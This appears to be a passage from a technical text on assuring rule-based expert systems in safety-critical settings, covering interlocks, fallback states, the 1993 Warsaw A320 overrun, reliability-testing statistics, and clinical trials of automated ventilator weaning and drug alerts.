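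### Desired and minimum competency

Nobody can specify the right decision for every case in advance, so Rushby suggested dividing the requirement in two. Desired competency describes how well the system should perform, usually compared with human experts, and may have to stay vague. Minimum competency defines how badly the system is allowed to perform, and can often be stated exactly. He thought that proof of minimum competency might decide whether people accept such software in critical uses.

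His example is AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best plan, or check whether a given plan was the best. At a minimum, though, a plan had to keep the aircraft within its balance limits at every stage of unloading, because crews sometimes drop equipment by parachute, and moving a tank in flight shifts the aircraft's balance. A separate program could calculate the center of gravity at each stage and reject any plan that broke the limits. That program would not need rules for choosing a good plan, so it could be much simpler than AALPS.

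Other tasks have no such test. If a system classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile, everything its builders know about the task is already in the rules, so there is no separate standard to check the answers against. Rushby proposed a partial requirement: an aircraft whose weapons radar has locked on to you is hostile, regardless of other evidence. He mentions a claim that British ships in the Falklands War did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their radar signature belonged to an ally, France. If the claim is true, a requirement like his could have overridden the signature.

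A setting inside the limits can still be wrong for a particular patient. Tighter limits would prevent more errors, but a system that could only set pressures between 12 and 14 cm H2O could not wean anyone.

### What each protection catches and misses

Builders can enforce these limits in several ways:

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | A setting outside fixed bounds | A wrong setting inside the bounds |
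| Rate limit | A sudden jump or a rapid series of changes | A harmful failure to change |
| Input plausibility check | Impossible readings and sensors that disagree | A believable reading that is wrong |
| Independent interlock | A dangerous command, if the interlock's own sensor shows the danger | Omissions, and dangers its sensor cannot detect |
| Second rule-based checker | Commands that break a written safety condition | Conditions that nobody wrote down |
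| General safety rules | Specific dangers that a broad principle covers | Dangers about which the system has no facts |
| Handover to a person | Problems the person recognizes in time | Problems that trigger no handover, or that develop too fast |

Rate limits are hard to set. A limit of 2 cm H2O every 5 minutes prevents a sudden jump but would allow the earlier example's three wrong reductions in a row, from 14 to 8. An additional limit of 4 cm H2O of reductions per hour would stop them at 10. The same hourly limit on increases would delay support for a patient who was rapidly getting worse, so increases and reductions need different limits.

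Plausibility checks can reject the readings that matter most. A check that discards respiratory rates above 60 breaths per minute removes some false readings, but a sick newborn can breathe that fast. The builder also has to decide what the system does after it rejects a reading. Keeping the last setting is easiest, but doing so let the reactor overheat.

An interlock is most useful when it measures something the rules do not use. NéoGanesh's three inputs might not reveal a failing heart, but if fluid then collected in the lungs, the patient's blood oxygen would fall. An interlock with its own oxygen sensor and power supply could block any reduction in support when blood oxygen was below 90%, even though no rule mentioned the heart.

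But blocking reductions does not give this patient more support. An interlock can only stop dangerous commands, so missing commands need an alarm or a fallback. The 90% limit also has no exception for patients with severe chronic lung disease. Their target range starts at 88%, so the interlock could keep interrupting their weaning needlessly.

### ELEKTRA's rule-based checker

A railway interlocking prevents signals and points (movable sections of track) from sending two trains into each other's path. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a rule-based module for carrying out safety checks in ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking from ITT-Austria. The prototype was to have about 100 to 200 safety assertions written as rules. An assertion might read: IF a train occupies a section of track, THEN no signal may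 let another train into it.

Railways suit this approach well. A section of track is either occupied or free, and engineers have had more than a century to learn which combinations are dangerous. When a check fails, the signals can stay red while the trains wait.

Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that development began in 1985, the first system entered service in 1989, and about 15 were operating by 1995. The system had two channels with different designs, so that a mistake in one was less likely to be in the other, and triplicated equipment to keep it running through breakdowns. The installation record is encouraging for the design as a whole, but it does not show how many dangerous commands the checks stopped.

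How much a second channel helps depends on whether the two channels make the same mistakes. Suppose a rule base gives a dangerous command in 1 of every 1,000 unusual cases, and a checker misses 1 dangerous command in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through in 1 of every 100,000 unusual cases. Now suppose that one dangerous command in ten comes from a fact that both teams overlooked. The checker misses all of these, and the combined rate becomes

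0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200.

Even a checker perfect on everything else would only improve this to 1 in 10,000. Shared gaps are probably a bigger problem in medicine than on a railway, because two teams writing rules for the same disease would read the same literature and might interview the same specialists.

### General safety rules in the RED project

RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) was a British project of the 1990s. It had a budget of £1.3 million over three years, according to Tech Monitor, and its members included the Imperial Cancer Research Fund and Lloyd's Register, which assesses engineering safety. RED addressed a problem that Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994) describe in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*. Even if a rule base has no demonstrable errors and the software works as intended, the advice can be unsafe because the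 underlying knowledge is incomplete. They call this the problem of consequential safety and consider it inevitable when builders work in a field that nobody fully understands.

The project responded by identifying general safety rules and writing a decision procedure that applied them explicitly. Cancer treatment was a natural source of such rules. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994) explains that all of an oncologist's decisions affect safety, because many treatments are toxic and the disease is severe. Hammond, Harris and colleagues reviewed the detailed plans for trials of cancer therapies before building a system called OaSiS (*Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*). Those plans already included many measures to prevent adverse events, detect them or reduce their effects.

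A general rule can cover far more cases than a specific one. Here is an invented example: IF a drug would worsen a side effect the patient already has from another drug, THEN do not recommend it without a specialist's review. Forty drugs form 780 pairs, and an author who wrote a separate rule for each dangerous pair could easily forget one. The general rule needs only a list of side effects for each drug, so adding a 41st drug requires only one more list.

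A later project planned to use "safety axioms" of this kind against unforeseeable hazards in cancer treatment, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. General rules can guard against a hazard that is a new combination of facts the system already has, but not when the deciding fact is missing. MYCIN did not represent its patient's loss of fluid, so a general rule against leaving dehydration untreated would have had nothing to match.

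General rules can also block good treatment. Doctors often give chemotherapy even though it worsens a side effect, because the alternative is to let the cancer grow. A rule that always blocked such drugs would harm patients by withholding treatment. If doctors could always override the rule, its protection would depend on their judgment.

### Safe states for a plant and a patient

After a protection rejects a command, engineers move the equipment to a safe state if possible. Many plants have a safe state that a controller can reach by stopping the feed of ingredients, opening the cooling fully and shutting the process down, although this usually means losing the batch. But a reactor that already holds fresh catalyst keeps producing heat after the feed stops, so its safe state needs running water, which may require a working pump and a power supply.

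A ventilator cannot be made safe by switching it off, because a patient who cannot breathe alone may suffer brain damage within minutes. Switching off the rules therefore means switching to another treatment, such as controlled ventilation, in which the machine delivers breaths at a fixed rate and a fixed pressure or volume. This mode can keep a patient alive if the rule-based program crashes or loses a sensor, and it still works in cases the rules do not cover because it does not use them.

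The fallback's settings can become wrong, however. Suppose it delivers 12 breaths per minute at a pressure of 10 cm H2O, and the patient's lungs take in 50 mL for each cm H2O, so each breath is 500 mL. About 150 mL of each breath only fills the airways, so the part of the lungs that exchanges gas receives 350 × 12 = 4,200 mL per minute. If the lungs become twice as stiff, each breath falls to 250 mL, and that part receives 100 × 12 = 1,200 mL per minute, a drop of 71% with no change in the settings. A fallback with a fixed volume would still deliver 500 mL, but it would need 20 cm H2O, and high pressures can injure the lungs.

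No fixed setting can clear a blocked breathing tube or drain air that has collected around a lung. An awake patient may struggle against breaths that do not match their own. The fallback also interrupts weaning, which does little harm once but could add days on the ventilator if it happened every night.

The fallback therefore mainly gives staff time to reach the patient. Handing over to a person works if the system detects that it needs help and the person arrives before the fallback becomes dangerous. Detection is often the harder condition to meet, because the system may not distinguish an unforeseen case from an ordinary one. Even if the handover is prompt, the clinician must still recognize the problem.

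### The A320 landing at Warsaw

Interlocks have their own conditions, which can also fail in unforeseen cases. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. Its braking logic was conventional, not an expert system, but it used if-then conditions in the same way.

After landing, an A320 raises spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. It also reverses the thrust of its engines. Either action could cause a crash in the air, so the logic allowed it only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions:

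- IF the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, OR the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots, THEN the spoilers may extend.
- IF the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, THEN the engines may reverse.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, but by then the wind had shifted to a tailwind of 18 knots, above the 10-knot limit. The wings were still supporting part of the aircraft's weight when its right landing gear touched the runway.

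| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | The right main landing gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | The pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | The left main landing gear touches down |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | The engines reach full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
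| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | The aircraft hits an embankment |

The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed at both landing gears, not on the shock absorbers, and began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The crash killed one of the pilots and a passenger, and seriously injured 51 people.

The commission gave the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause. The pilots had not taken account of the tailwind, and they could have taken off again after first touching down. But the commission added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. The crew could not override the logic, and the commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

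Even an override that responded immediately might not have stopped the aircraft on the runway. Judging by the recorded speeds, the same braking would have needed to start roughly six seconds earlier, and the pilots selected reverse thrust five seconds before the left landing gear touched down. An override would also have made it easier to reverse the engines in the air by mistake.

Harper argues that the design had no flaw, because braking with the weight on one side could have swung the aircraft off the side of the runway, and so it was right for the logic to delay braking. He wrote partly from memory, and his account differs from the official one in places. For example, he says that the uneven weight directly held back the wheel brakes. His argument is also weaker for the spoilers, which would have reduced lift on both wings and helped bring the left landing gear down.

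He is more convincing when he says that the logic did what its designers specified. They needed to know whether the aircraft was on the ground, and used the load and wheel speed on both sides as a proxy. For nine seconds, only one side was on the ground and the proxy gave the wrong result. The logic protected against braking in the air at the risk of failing to brake on the ground. An oxygen interlock on a ventilator involves a similar trade-off. Blocking reductions in support whenever the oxygen reading is low prevents some premature weaning, but a loose sensor could keep a recovering patient on the machine.

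### Remove, isolate or withdraw

Harper's paper came out of an email discussion among safety engineers and repeats advice that four of them worked out together. An engineer asked to put AI into a safety-critical system should first consider redesigning the system without it. If the customer refuses, the engineer should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, based on a hazard analysis of the whole system. If neither is possible, the engineer should withdraw from the project. Peter Ladkin, one of the engineers in the discussion, argued that professional codes of conduct support this last step, because engineers have a duty to tell customers when the state of the art cannot deliver what they want.

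This advice was for systems in the year 2000, and part of the concern behind it does not apply to a fixed rule base. The discussion began when an engineer asked how anyone could assure a system that changes itself as it learns. NéoGanesh's rules stayed the same from one patient to the next, so engineers could at least analyze the version that would run.

If the expert system is removed, someone or something else has to make its decisions. The reactor that overheated and the A320 both used conventional logic. If a hospital removes an automated weaning system, a nurse or doctor has to adjust the support, and they may be busy with another patient for an hour. A fair comparison weighs the harm the rules would cause against the harm from the alternative, including delays.

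In *Guest Editorial*, which introduces a journal issue on such systems, Robertson (1997) argues that the danger depends on where people use them. He says occasional errors may be acceptable in a system that supports operators rather than replacing them. Like McCarthy's defense of MYCIN, this is a much stronger argument for using a system as an adviser than for running it in a closed loop.

Isolation is a strong reason to keep the rules in a plant where a simple interlock can detect the danger and shut the process down. An error in the rules may then ruin a batch but is less likely to injure anyone. The case is weaker for weaning, because the limits still allow some harmful settings and the fallback is itself a treatment with risks. A hospital would need evidence that patients do better with the system, errors included, than with its usual care. Harper's third option is right when a closed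 loop would face a fast-developing danger with no sensor to detect it and no fallback to keep the patient or plant safe.

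## Testing and trials: how much evidence rules out a rare harm

The only way to find out whether patients do better with a closed-loop system than with ordinary care is to run the system. Builders usually start with tests that cannot hurt anyone and finish with a trial on patients. Even a large trial includes few people with any one rare condition, so a good result still leaves some risk. Simple arithmetic shows how large that risk could be.

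### From recorded cases to live patients

The cheapest test is replay, in which the team feeds the system measurements from past patients and compares its decisions with what the staff did. A computer can work through years of records quickly, and some of those patients had combinations of illnesses that no rule author considered. Replay can therefore reveal patients for whom no rule fires, or for whom the system does something that alarms a specialist.

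Replaying old patient records through the system cannot show how patients would have responded to its decisions. Suppose the record shows pressure support of 14 cm H2O at 2:00 a.m., and the system would have lowered it to 12. The readings at 2:05 come from a patient who was still receiving 14, so they don't show how that patient would have coped with 12. A fair replay therefore has to test one decision at a time, so it cannot expose several small errors that add up. It also can't reveal a danger sign that nobody recorded, such as a baby's sick eyes.

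In a simulation, the system's actions change a model of the patient or plant, so testers can see small errors build up over simulated hours. A random generator can also produce combinations of conditions too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a ward. But a simulation can miss harms that depend on something the model leaves out or gets wrong. For example, a simulator that models the lungs without the heart would never show the ventilator and fluid rules triggering each other. If the same specialists advised on the rules and the simulator, both may omit the same fact.

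Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, such as by freezing a sensor at its last value or sending a false signal. It could have exposed the rule that let the reactor overheat. Suppose testers simulate an eight-hour batch 480 times and send the false low-oil signal one minute later in each run. If the dangerous period lasts 20 minutes, about 20 runs will end with an overheated batch, whereas a single run with the signal sent at a random moment has a 4% chance of finding the problem. This method is good at finding unexpected moments when a known fault is dangerous, but testers cannot inject a fault they haven't thought of.

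The team can then connect the system to live patients without letting anyone act on its output, which is often called silent or shadow mode. The system receives data from a working ward, where sensors come loose, nurses suction breathing tubes, and patients arrive with conditions that were absent from the old records. This can go on for months at little risk. Reviewers usually look at cases in which the system and the staff disagreed, so they tend to miss cases where both wrongly did nothing. As in replay, the patient never receives the system's treatment.

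In a controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to the system or to usual care and measure which group does better. The trial can reveal an unexpected harm if the researchers record the outcome in which it appears.

Tests and trials should count every harm, whether or not the program has a bug. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a response before the deadline, because AI planning programs can fail even after programmers have removed every bug. A rule base that works as written can also harm a patient, as MYCIN's cholera advice would have done.

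### The rule of three

Suppose the system has the same probability *p* of harming each patient, and one patient's outcome does not affect another's. A single patient escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A trial without any harm cannot show that *p* is zero, but it makes large values of *p* implausible. The usual upper limit is the value at which a harm-free trial would happen only 5% of the time:

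(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 1,000 patients and no harm, the upper limit on the risk is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. The true risk may be far lower, but the trial gives good grounds to exclude only risks above 0.3%. To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, a hospital would need 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 patients with no harm. If one patient were harmed, it would need about 470,000 patients to support the same claim.

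The same formula gives the chance that a trial includes no one with a rare condition. If 1 patient in 2,000 has the condition, the chance that a trial of 1,000 patients includes none of them is (1,999 ÷ 2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Patients treated, none harmed | Upper limit on the risk | Chance that a condition found in 1 of 2,000 patients is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 61% |
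| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically zero |

Including one patient with the condition may not be enough. If the rules harm one in five of the people who have it, the risk across all patients is 1 in 10,000. It takes about 30,000 patients, none of them harmed, to rule out a risk that high.

The formula needs independent cases, so *n* should be the number of patients, not the number of decisions. A weaning system that decides every 5 minutes makes 864 decisions about a patient in three days, or 864,000 for 1,000 such patients. Dividing 3 by 864,000 gives 0.00035% per decision, which is falsely reassuring because decisions about the same patient are not independent. If one of the patients has undetected heart failure, it is present during all 864 decisions about that patient, and the other 999 patients provide no evidence about how the system handles it.

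The formula also assumes that researchers can tell when the system caused a harm. A burst pipe in a plant is easy to notice, but many intensive care patients die whatever the ventilator does. Suppose 37% of patients die under usual care and the system adds one death per 1,000 patients. A trial that compared only death rates would need about 3.7 million patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Investigators therefore have to examine individual deaths for signs that the system contributed, and the system's log may not show those signs.

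### When the rules or the patients change

According to Rushby, how often software fails depends mainly on how many faults it has and the circumstances in which people use it. In his illustration, a text editor has a 97% chance of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only an 83% chance when a hacker does, because the hacker uses it in ways that expose more of its faults.

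Even if a trial accurately reflects the risk at one hospital, the risk can be much higher at another with different patients. Suppose a ventilator-weaning system harms half of the patients with a certain lung disease. In a general hospital where 1 patient in 2,000 has the disease, the overall risk is 1 in 4,000, and a trial of 1,000 patients has a 78% chance of finding no harm. In a specialist center where 1 patient in 50 has the disease, the risk is 1 in 100, so the center can expect the system to harm about ten of its first 1,000 patients.

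New rules can also invalidate old results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program less reliable than before, with no limit on how much worse. The only apparent way they see to gain confidence that a repair has added no new fault is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure. Taken strictly, this means the count of harm-free patients must restart from zero after every change.

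A team can sometimes keep part of the old evidence after adding a rule. If the new rule can only fire for patients with a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck), results from all other patients may still apply. The team has to prove that they do, which includes showing that the rule does not change a shared fact or alter which of two other rules takes priority. Old results may also no longer apply after the inference engine is replaced, even if nobody edits a rule, because the rules may run in a different order. The thruster program in the NASA study depended on the way one version of CLIPS ordered its rules.

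### Limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is far stricter than anything a hospital trial could support. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider testing a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. It fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would need to run for about 1.14 million years before testers could expect to see one failure. Running 10 copies at once would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than 10.

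Fixing each bug as it appears and predicting the program's final reliability from the rate of improvement would require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug was harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

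Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, this ratio had risen to 70, because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

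They then asked what a person should conclude from a test without any failures. If that person has no earlier reason to trust or distrust the program, the probability that a program which has run for time *t*₀ without failing will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 9%. Testers would have to see a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of running for a billion more.

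A good record on earlier projects is only limited evidence that the next system will be ultra-reliable. If a company's development method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all of its past *n* projects, and we assume no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short, even if it is as similar to the earlier ones as they were to each other.

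Littlewood and Strigini explain that the builder can't avoid the problem by adding a second, separately written program either. Some inputs are harder for every programmer to handle, so both programs may fail on them, and measuring how often that happens would again take an impossible amount of testing.

These results are less discouraging for a slow rule base with a more modest target. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes less time when a system makes few decisions and testers can simulate each one quickly. Applied to a weaning system that decides every 5 minutes, with 0.1 seconds per simulated decision, their formula gives a testing time of about 380 years for the one-in-a-billion target and about two weeks for a target of 1 failure in 100,000 ten-hour periods.

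Two weeks of testing is feasible, but it covers 12 million decisions, too many for doctors to judge. The team needs a test oracle, a program or person that determines whether each output is correct. If a program does this job, it may have the same gaps as the rules. The formula also requires each decision to be an independent draw from the situations that the system will meet in use, but a type of patient that nobody foresaw will be missing from the simulator's 12 million cases as well as from the rules.

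### Combining tests with other evidence

If testing alone doesn't give enough confidence, the rest has to come from other evidence, such as proofs, the quality of the development process or experience with similar systems. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor turns this earlier evidence into a starting probability and then updates it with the test results.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a rule base never causes a certain harm and that it causes the harm in 1 of 1,000 patients. The system then treats 3,000 patients without the harm. A rule base with the fault would have only about a 5% chance of this result, so the probability that the rules are free of the fault rises from 50% to 95%. If the suspected fault would affect only 1 patient in 100,000, the same trial raises the probability from 50% to 51%. An assessor who is 99% sure after the trial that the rules are free of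 this rarer fault must have been about 99% sure before it.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that good test results on top of a good development record justify more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the amount of testing was no longer always the limit. They thought that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then became more important. They also put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults of the relevant kind. Careful design and proof give much more direct evidence that a program has no such faults than that it has a particular failure rate, such as 1 in 100,000.

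This idea works better for a limit that a team can prove, such as a maximum pressure, than for a rule base's clinical judgment. Even a proof is hard to convert into a number, because, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, nobody collects data on how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

Some engineers reject such probabilities. They argue that nobody can measure the chance of a design fault and that asking for a number encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about methods still disagree about which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question of probability. The objection has force when an assessor picks a starting figure of 99% because the project needs it, but it is much weaker if the assessor has to show where the figure came from, since a hospital can then learn from a low figure how little anyone knows. Littlewood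 and Strigini also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

### Trials of automated ventilation

Researchers have tested automated ventilation in many randomized trials, most of them small. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 trials with 5,052 participants and was written for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Together, the trials compared 11 closed-loop systems with ordinary weaning by staff, with or without a written protocol.

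Patients on the automated systems spent 24% less time on the ventilator (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%), and their stays in intensive care were 14% shorter. Their risk of needing the breathing tube put back in was 27% lower, and their risk of a tracheostomy was 25% lower. For adults, NEJM Clinician puts the absolute differences at 1.7 fewer days on the ventilator and 3.7 fewer reinserted tubes per 100 patients.

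Rose and colleagues rate this evidence as moderately certain and report no evidence of harm. This is reassuring about common harms but does not exclude rare ones. Among 3,620 patients in the trials that counted deaths, 618 died. The risk of death with automation was between 18% lower and 7% higher than without it, and a 7% increase would mean about 12 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Dividing 3 by 5,052 does not give a valid upper limit on the rate of a rare harm either, because a fault in one product would not appear in trials of the other ten. The evidence for children is very limited, with 218 participants in three trials.

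The largest recent trial is ACTiVE, which tested Hamilton's INTELLiVENT-ASV, most of which is not rule-based. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports that seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults between October 2020 and June 2025, within an hour of the start of ventilation. In the comparison group, staff adjusted the ventilator manually. Both groups followed standard protocols for sedation and weaning. The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 on which a patient was alive and breathing without the machine.

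| Outcome | Closed loop (602 patients) | Conventional ventilation (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Death within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Time on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Severely low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mostly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The difference in ventilator-free days could easily have been due to chance. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal by intensive care doctors, adds that the differences in low oxygen and rescue treatment were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had compared.

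The earlier trials together found that automation shortened ventilation, but ACTiVE did not. NEJM Clinician notes that most of the earlier trials were small or took place in units where practice varied, which may explain the difference. Automation may help mainly by applying the same good practice every hour, which would add little in units that already follow a strict protocol. If so, an understaffed hospital could gain more from the system than the ACTiVE hospitals did, but ACTiVE did not include such hospitals.

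The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated closed-loop modes, which is too strong for rare harms. Even if none of the 602 patients in the closed-loop group had suffered a harm that doctors could trace to the system, the rule of three would exclude only risks above about 0.5%. A condition found in 1 of 2,000 patients would have a 74% chance of not appearing in a group that size. The comparison of deaths is weaker still, since by a rough calculation the result is compatible with anything from 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 6 more.

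The trial also left out many of the patients who would have tested the system hardest. *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), the trial's protocol, lists exclusions that include severe obesity, stiff lungs from earlier disease, several nerve and muscle disorders, and conditions that make pulse oximetry unreliable. One such condition is carbon monoxide poisoning, which can make a clip-on sensor show a normal oxygen level in a patient who is short of oxygen. It was right to protect these patients from an unproven treatment, but a hospital that uses the system on someone with unrecognized carbon monoxide poisoning is relying on it in a situation that ACTiVE avoided.

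The researchers left another 313 patients out of the analysis, including 150 assigned to the closed loop, because they did not obtain written consent after the trial had begun. If the system harmed any of those 150, the published results would not show it. Botta and colleagues also let staff change the settings whenever they were worried about a patient, so the trial tested the system together with attentive staff. Some of the system's errors may have done no harm because a nurse corrected them.

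A smaller trial at one center tested computer advice for 248 children with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The strategy combined advice from a program called REDvent with pressure readings from the esophagus, which show how hard a child is working to breathe. According to Medical Dialogues' *Pediatric ARDS Study Shows Early Weaning Benefit With Lung-Diaphragm Protective Ventilation*, the researchers randomly assigned children twice, once for the acute phase and again for weaning from the ventilator, and the results suggest that the strategy can speed up weaning. Because the trial tested the program and the pressure readings together, another hospital might not get the same benefit from the program alone.

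Researchers can get an answer with fewer patients by giving each one both treatments in turn. In the INTELLiPOWER trial, patients received three hours each of automated and conventional ventilation in random order, while researchers measured mechanical power, the energy the ventilator delivers to the lungs each minute. *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients* reports that automated ventilation reduced mechanical power in patients who were not breathing for themselves, but not in the group as a whole.

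In this design, the order of treatments can bias the comparison. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* warns that when automation comes first, staff tend to copy its settings after switching back, so its researchers always tested conventional ventilation first. That avoids the copying, but if a patient would have improved over those hours anyway, the improvement makes automation look better. A harm that takes days to develop will not appear within three hours in either order.

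Usual care also causes rare harms, including mistakes by doctors and nurses that a trial of a machine will not count. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with a system that performs as well as the average in the Cochrane review. It would avoid about 37 reinserted breathing tubes. If a hidden fault seriously injured one patient, many people would still accept the system, because refusing it would mean 37 extra procedures. If the fault affected 1 patient in 50, the system would cause 20 serious injuries, which could outweigh the benefit. The trials support accepting the system much more than refusing it, because a well-monitored study would probably notice 20 serious injuries. However, the one patient in 1,000 injured by a rarer fault could be safer on a ward without the system.

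### A trial of a near hard-stop drug alert

A rule can do what its designers intended and still cause harm. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a computer rule that blocked orders for the combination. According to Penn Medicine, the block was nearly a hard stop, which clinicians could bypass only through a deliberately inconvenient procedure.

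The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new near-hard-stop alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, which triggered 342 alerts. They gave up the order, meaning that they did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, in 57.2% of cases with the near hard stop and 13.5% in the comparison group.

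After about six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the near hard-stop group had received a drug late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm. Some patients, including some people with HIV, need both drugs, and the rule lacked the right exception for them.

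The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem, because an order that a clinician gave up counted as a success even if the patient needed it. The researchers found the delays because they also monitored what happened to patients. Penn Medicine reports that the ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

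The delays were also common enough to find, affecting four patients in 194 near hard-stop alerts, or about 1 in 50. If delays had been a hundred times rarer, there would have been only about a 4% chance of seeing even one in the same number of alerts.

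## Relying on a clinician or operator to catch the error

Builders often rely on a person to step in when a case falls outside the rules, as staff could in the ACTiVE trial. This prevents harm only if the person notices the problem, knows a better action, has enough time, and can take control. If each condition is met 90% of the time when the earlier ones are met, the person prevents the harm in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

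### The user as a filter for bad advice

In the 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods examined the typical expert system of the time, which asked its user for data and then gave an answer. The user had to collect the data and filter out wrong answers. But builders usually judged such a system by whether its answers were correct, as in the test of MYCIN on meningitis cases. That test did not measure how often a doctor would recognize a wrong recommendation, and Woods wrote that very little was known about this ability.

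He suggested studying it as a signal detection problem, which distinguishes between how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence they want before they reject an answer. Two nurses may be equally good at spotting bad advice, yet one may override advice far more often because she needs less evidence.

Training can improve the first ability, but the second depends partly on what happens to people who override the system. Woods describes a double bind in which the user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers. Someone who expects severe blame for a mistaken override may never override the system, while another user may find reasons to reject everything, and in both cases the user is no longer separating good advice from bad.

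A user could also work out an answer before looking at the system's. This is a good check, but it takes about as long as working without the system. It also fails when the user overlooks something that the rules also omit.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system was designed for technicians mainly to carry out its tests and enter the results. But they also needed knowledge and active involvement to interpret vague instructions, recover from mistakes, and deal with situations outside the system's competence. A hospital that buys an expert system so that less experienced staff can do a specialist's work may therefore be removing the knowledge it needs when the system fails.

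### Pilots who received a poor route

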